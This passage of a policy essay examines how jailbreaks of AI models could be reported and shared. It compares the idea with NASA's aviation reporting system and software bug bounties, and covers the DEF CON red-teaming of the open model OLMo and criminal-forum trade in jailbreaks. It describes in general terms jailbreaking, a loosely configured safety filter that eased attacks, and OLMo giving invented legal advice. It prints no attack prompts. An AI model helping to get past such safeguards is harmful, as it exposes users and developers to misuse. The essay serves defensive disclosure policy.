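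CERT/CC can warn a developer, and publish when an embargo ends, without the developer's permission, and it did both in 2025. A clearinghouse could therefore warn developers that refuse to join, but it would need their cooperation to learn whether they had fixed anything or what their own testers had found.

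## How a habit of reporting can be built

A clearinghouse is useful only if people send it their findings. Longpre says someone who finds a flaw in an AI system tends to keep quiet, email one company or post about it on social media. Pilots and software researchers were once reluctant to report problems too, but both now report them in large numbers.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AI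 developers have a similar problem when one company blocks a jailbreak and its rivals never hear of it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA has no such power over them, and it has run the system since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

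1. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. Staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts whoever can correct the problem and publishes its findings.

NASA passes on names only if a report describes a crime or an accident. The FAA promises not to use any other report to punish anyone.

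The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, and the receipt can then protect the person who reported it from a penalty. The FAA can record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within 10 days and had no other violation in the past five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have a reason to report quickly, even when they think nobody noticed.

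NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Trust may not explain all of the growth, since airlines can now send their internal reports to NASA electronically. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA called the 2023 surge a sign of a "healthy safety culture". That is plausible, but nobody can count the accidents the reports prevented.

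Much of this doesn't transfer to AI. Pilots report their own mistakes, while someone who reports a jailbreak is usually describing a weakness in someone else's product. Jailbreaking is also deliberate, and the FAA's immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, so a safe harbor for AI researchers has to depend on why they broke the rules and how carefully they did it. Unlike a pilot's report, a jailbreak report is still dangerous after the names are removed.

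The separation between receiving reports and punishing people would transfer well. A developer could have different staff receive reports and ban users. It could also copy the receipt by promising not to ban anyone who reports a jailbreak within 10 days of finding it and hasn't misused it. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 order. CERT/CC is closer to NASA's position because it doesn't regulate anyone.

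### From legal threats to bounties

Software companies and the people who found flaws in their products spent decades learning to trust each other, but some companies still respond to reports with legal threats. Netscape, an early browser maker, began paying for reports in 1995 (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*). The US Justice Department didn't tell prosecutors to stop charging good-faith researchers until 2022, so companies didn't have to wait for the government to change its policy.

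A bounty gives finders a reason to follow the company's rules and gives the company time to repair the flaw. Companies also learned that ignoring finders could harm them. In an argument summarised by *Policy Pulse*, the journalist Zack Whittaker describes several companies that had no security contact. People who found flaws in their systems went to reporters instead, and the resulting stories hurt the companies' reputations more than the flaws did.

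By 2024 Google was paying researchers about $12 million a year, according to Longpre. But the practice has spread unevenly. Akgul and colleagues counted about 3,300 bounty programmes worldwide on the two largest platforms, compared with more than 10,000 software publishers in the United States alone. They also cite a finding that 80% of the Forbes 500 had no disclosure programme.

The large AI developers run bounties for ordinary security flaws but have extended them to few kinds of jailbreak. Bounties can also restrict disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that non-disclosure agreements in software bounties have begun to erode the norm that people who find flaws may eventually publish them.

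### 495 hackers and one open model

In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas invited people to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The event tested Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the procedure that Cattell and colleagues had proposed that year. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days, and the judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund.

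Participants had to show that OLMo fell short of a claim in its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious. Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each problem was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the documentation. They fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick initial checks. Volunteers advocated for the participants and helped them improve weak reports. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the judges only the attempts that worked.

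Most reports failed the first check. Many participants were used to ordinary security work, where one working attack is enough to prove a flaw, and they sent a single prompt that made the model misbehave, but the judges wanted evidence of a pattern. During the first day the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the smaller reward for jailbreaks.

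One security engineer disliked this change, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to make a stronger case. He won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus, and his $2,350 total was nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Small rewards can teach newcomers what a good report looks like, but a programme must limit how many it pays.

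Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges responded by changing the documentation to rule out that use. A careful business would now know not to rely on the model for legal advice, but the model would still give it.

The organisers had planned everything in three months, using four pieces of software. Participants could label an answer as harmful only in the text of the report. While reading reports, the judges also discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set up too loosely. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier.

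McGregor and colleagues concluded that the event would have failed without in-person help. The rewards came to only $37 per report, so the experts' time was probably the larger cost. The Allen Institute also invited attacks on a model it had already released openly. A commercial developer with trade secrets to protect might be less accommodating.

### What finders want

Akgul and colleagues studied people who hunt for bugs in ordinary software. They asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the 54 resulting factors, and interviewed 24. They calculated a score for each factor from the ratings. The table shows some of these scores, which are comparable only within the same column.

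| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Problem with bug hunting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing replies | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions, such as a reduced reward | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | Limits on publishing | 0.041 |
| Gifts and merchandise | 0.013 | Fear of legal threats | 0.028 |

The chance that a bug hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. A hunter would therefore consider slow replies a worse problem than legal threats about 82% of the time. Reputation was among the least important benefits, which suggests that public thanks are a poor substitute for pay.

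The survey covered people who already took part in bounties, most of which permit the testing they invite, so it probably missed anyone who stayed away because of a non-disclosure agreement or the fear of a lawsuit. This may explain why legal threats and limits on publishing scored low despite what AI researchers ask for. Most respondents were also under 30, and few had a postgraduate degree, so the results are weak evidence about academics who need to publish. Even so, hunters valued being able to learn from other people's published reports, and they would have less to learn from if finders stayed silent.

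Developers could deal with the worst complaint cheaply, by sending more than the automated reply that Barton-Cooper got from SpaceXAI.

### When nobody reads the reports

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that collect reports of ways to bypass AI safeguards. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents them as an adaptation of ordinary vulnerability disclosure. They cover both programmes that pay for reports and those that only accept them. Under the principles, a developer should define the scope clearly, carry out its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique number.

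The two agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies want developers to have mature security management before starting a programme, because developers without it may mishandle reports. The agencies left open what incentives to offer and how public the programmes should be.

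An understaffed programme can do harm because finders usually stay silent after they report. Suppose 100 reports arrive each week and the staff can check 30. After six weeks 420 are waiting, and a new report will wait 14 weeks before anyone reads it. A 90-day embargo would expire before then, and the finder's silence would have made users no safer than if the company had no programme.

AI has made this more likely. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, opened a bug bounty in April 2019 and closed it on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) says the closure was an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, used the term for floods of AI-generated reports, according to the news site LWN. He estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that the rate had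 fallen to one in 20 or 30. He suspected that people were sending the AI-generated reports for the money, since curl paid between $500 and $10,000.

Closing a bounty removes the reward for honest finders too. Better AI models have since changed the problem, and from about March 2026 curl's maintainers were dealing with a flood of good reports instead of bad ones. Filtering out bad reports wouldn't help much with that, so the remaining options are more staff, or AI tools that can check a report and test a fix.

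McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that would let a programme prioritise people with a good record. This would save time, but it could delay a first-time finder's report of a serious jailbreak. Requiring a complete log of attempts seems fairer, because it lets staff check a newcomer's evidence quickly.

### Would finders sell jailbreaks to criminals?

Anthropic has warned that badly paid researchers might sell jailbreaks on the black market, but it is more cautious in two documents from May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it expects its bounty to bring in jailbreaks that people might otherwise have sold, shared or not reported. But in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it thinks someone planning a biological or similar attack is unlikely to buy a secret jailbreak. The seller would have to find it well before anyone else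 did, and every buyer would have to keep it secret instead of claiming the bounty.

The top reward was then $26,000. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester needed about 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, so a tester who succeeded would earn about $520 an hour. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four completed all eight. If ten skilled testers each spent 50 hours and only one succeeded, they would average $52 an hour, and nine would get nothing. Paying for partial results might attract more people than raising the top reward.

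The best evidence on actual sales comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026). They searched an archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI, collecting about 98,000 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the search to July 2026. They read more than 3,000 threads closely.

People on these forums wanted jailbreaks, but there was little sign of a lucrative market. Sellers advertised chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards, but most of the discussion was speculation or requests for free access. People claiming to have made one such product admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually worked for a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, whose jailbreaks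 keep working. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) similarly found that only 32 of 16,106 listings collected from three underground forums concerned models without safeguards. In some of those, users explained how to set one up instead of buying one.

These studies can't rule out private sales. Hughes and colleagues looked at low-level forums, not at spies or organised gangs, and a criminal with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show demand, but they don't show that anyone bought a jailbreak from a researcher who might have reported it for a bounty instead.

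On this evidence, a finder without a bounty is more likely to post a jailbreak or keep quiet than to sell it. Bounties are still worth paying, since criminals can use a posted jailbreak for free. Because finders are less likely to sell, developers don't have to outbid a black market. Quick repairs should also hold down black-market prices, because few buyers would pay much for a jailbreak likely to stop working within a week. Anthropic monitors black markets and plans to consider higher rewards if jailbreaks are worth more there than it pays. Publishing what it has found could make the case for bounties much stronger or weaker.

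### What each party could do

The parties hold back findings for different reasons, so no single reform would lead all of them to share more. Each party could still start sharing more without waiting for the others.

| Party | What would lead it to share more | What it could do alone | What needs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders | Pay, quick replies, and no fear of bans or lawsuits | Log failed attempts as well as successes, and report to every affected developer | Legal protection |
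| Developers | Time to respond before officials act, and rivals that publish their failures too | Accept jailbreaks, set a date for replying, and let finders warn rivals | A common severity scale and a clearinghouse |
| Deployers | Early warning about flaws in the models they use | Publish a contact and forward users' reports to the developer | A right to notice in their contracts |
| Lawmakers and regulators | Reports detailed enough to act on | Read reports from the public, and keep the staff who receive them apart from enforcement | New laws on flaws that haven't caused harm |
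| Security agencies | Evidence that disclosure costs them little intelligence | Tell developers by default about jailbreaks of closed domestic models | Agreements with other governments |

Developers can do the most on their own, and they could start with their confidentiality terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these terms to let finders notify governments and other affected companies. They also suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade. A senior manager would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the developer would have to count it in its published statistics. Any developer could adopt this appeals process without waiting for an industry-wide panel.

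It is harder to see what governments could offer developers. The FAA's immunity works because the FAA can punish pilots, but the American state laws don't fine a developer just for having a flaw, so there is no penalty to waive. After June, developers have more reason to fear a sudden order to withdraw a product. The Commerce Department could promise to show a developer its evidence and allow a fixed time for a reply before restricting a model, except when people are in immediate danger. It could adopt this policy without a new law. The promise should cover only developers that report a flaw promptly, or it would protect those that hide one.

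Britain could also do more to protect finders. Its agencies encourage programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but British security researchers have no statutory defence if they are accused of hacking. According to *Policy Pulse*, campaigners list Australia, Belgium, France and Germany among the countries that already protect such researchers. Parliament would have to create a statutory defence, but a developer can already authorise testing of its own model.

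The cost of handling reports shouldn't stop a large developer. If it received 200 jailbreak reports a month, spent an hour on each and needed two more working days for one in ten, the work would take about 520 hours a month, or a little over three full-time staff. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can afford that, though a small open-source project probably can't.
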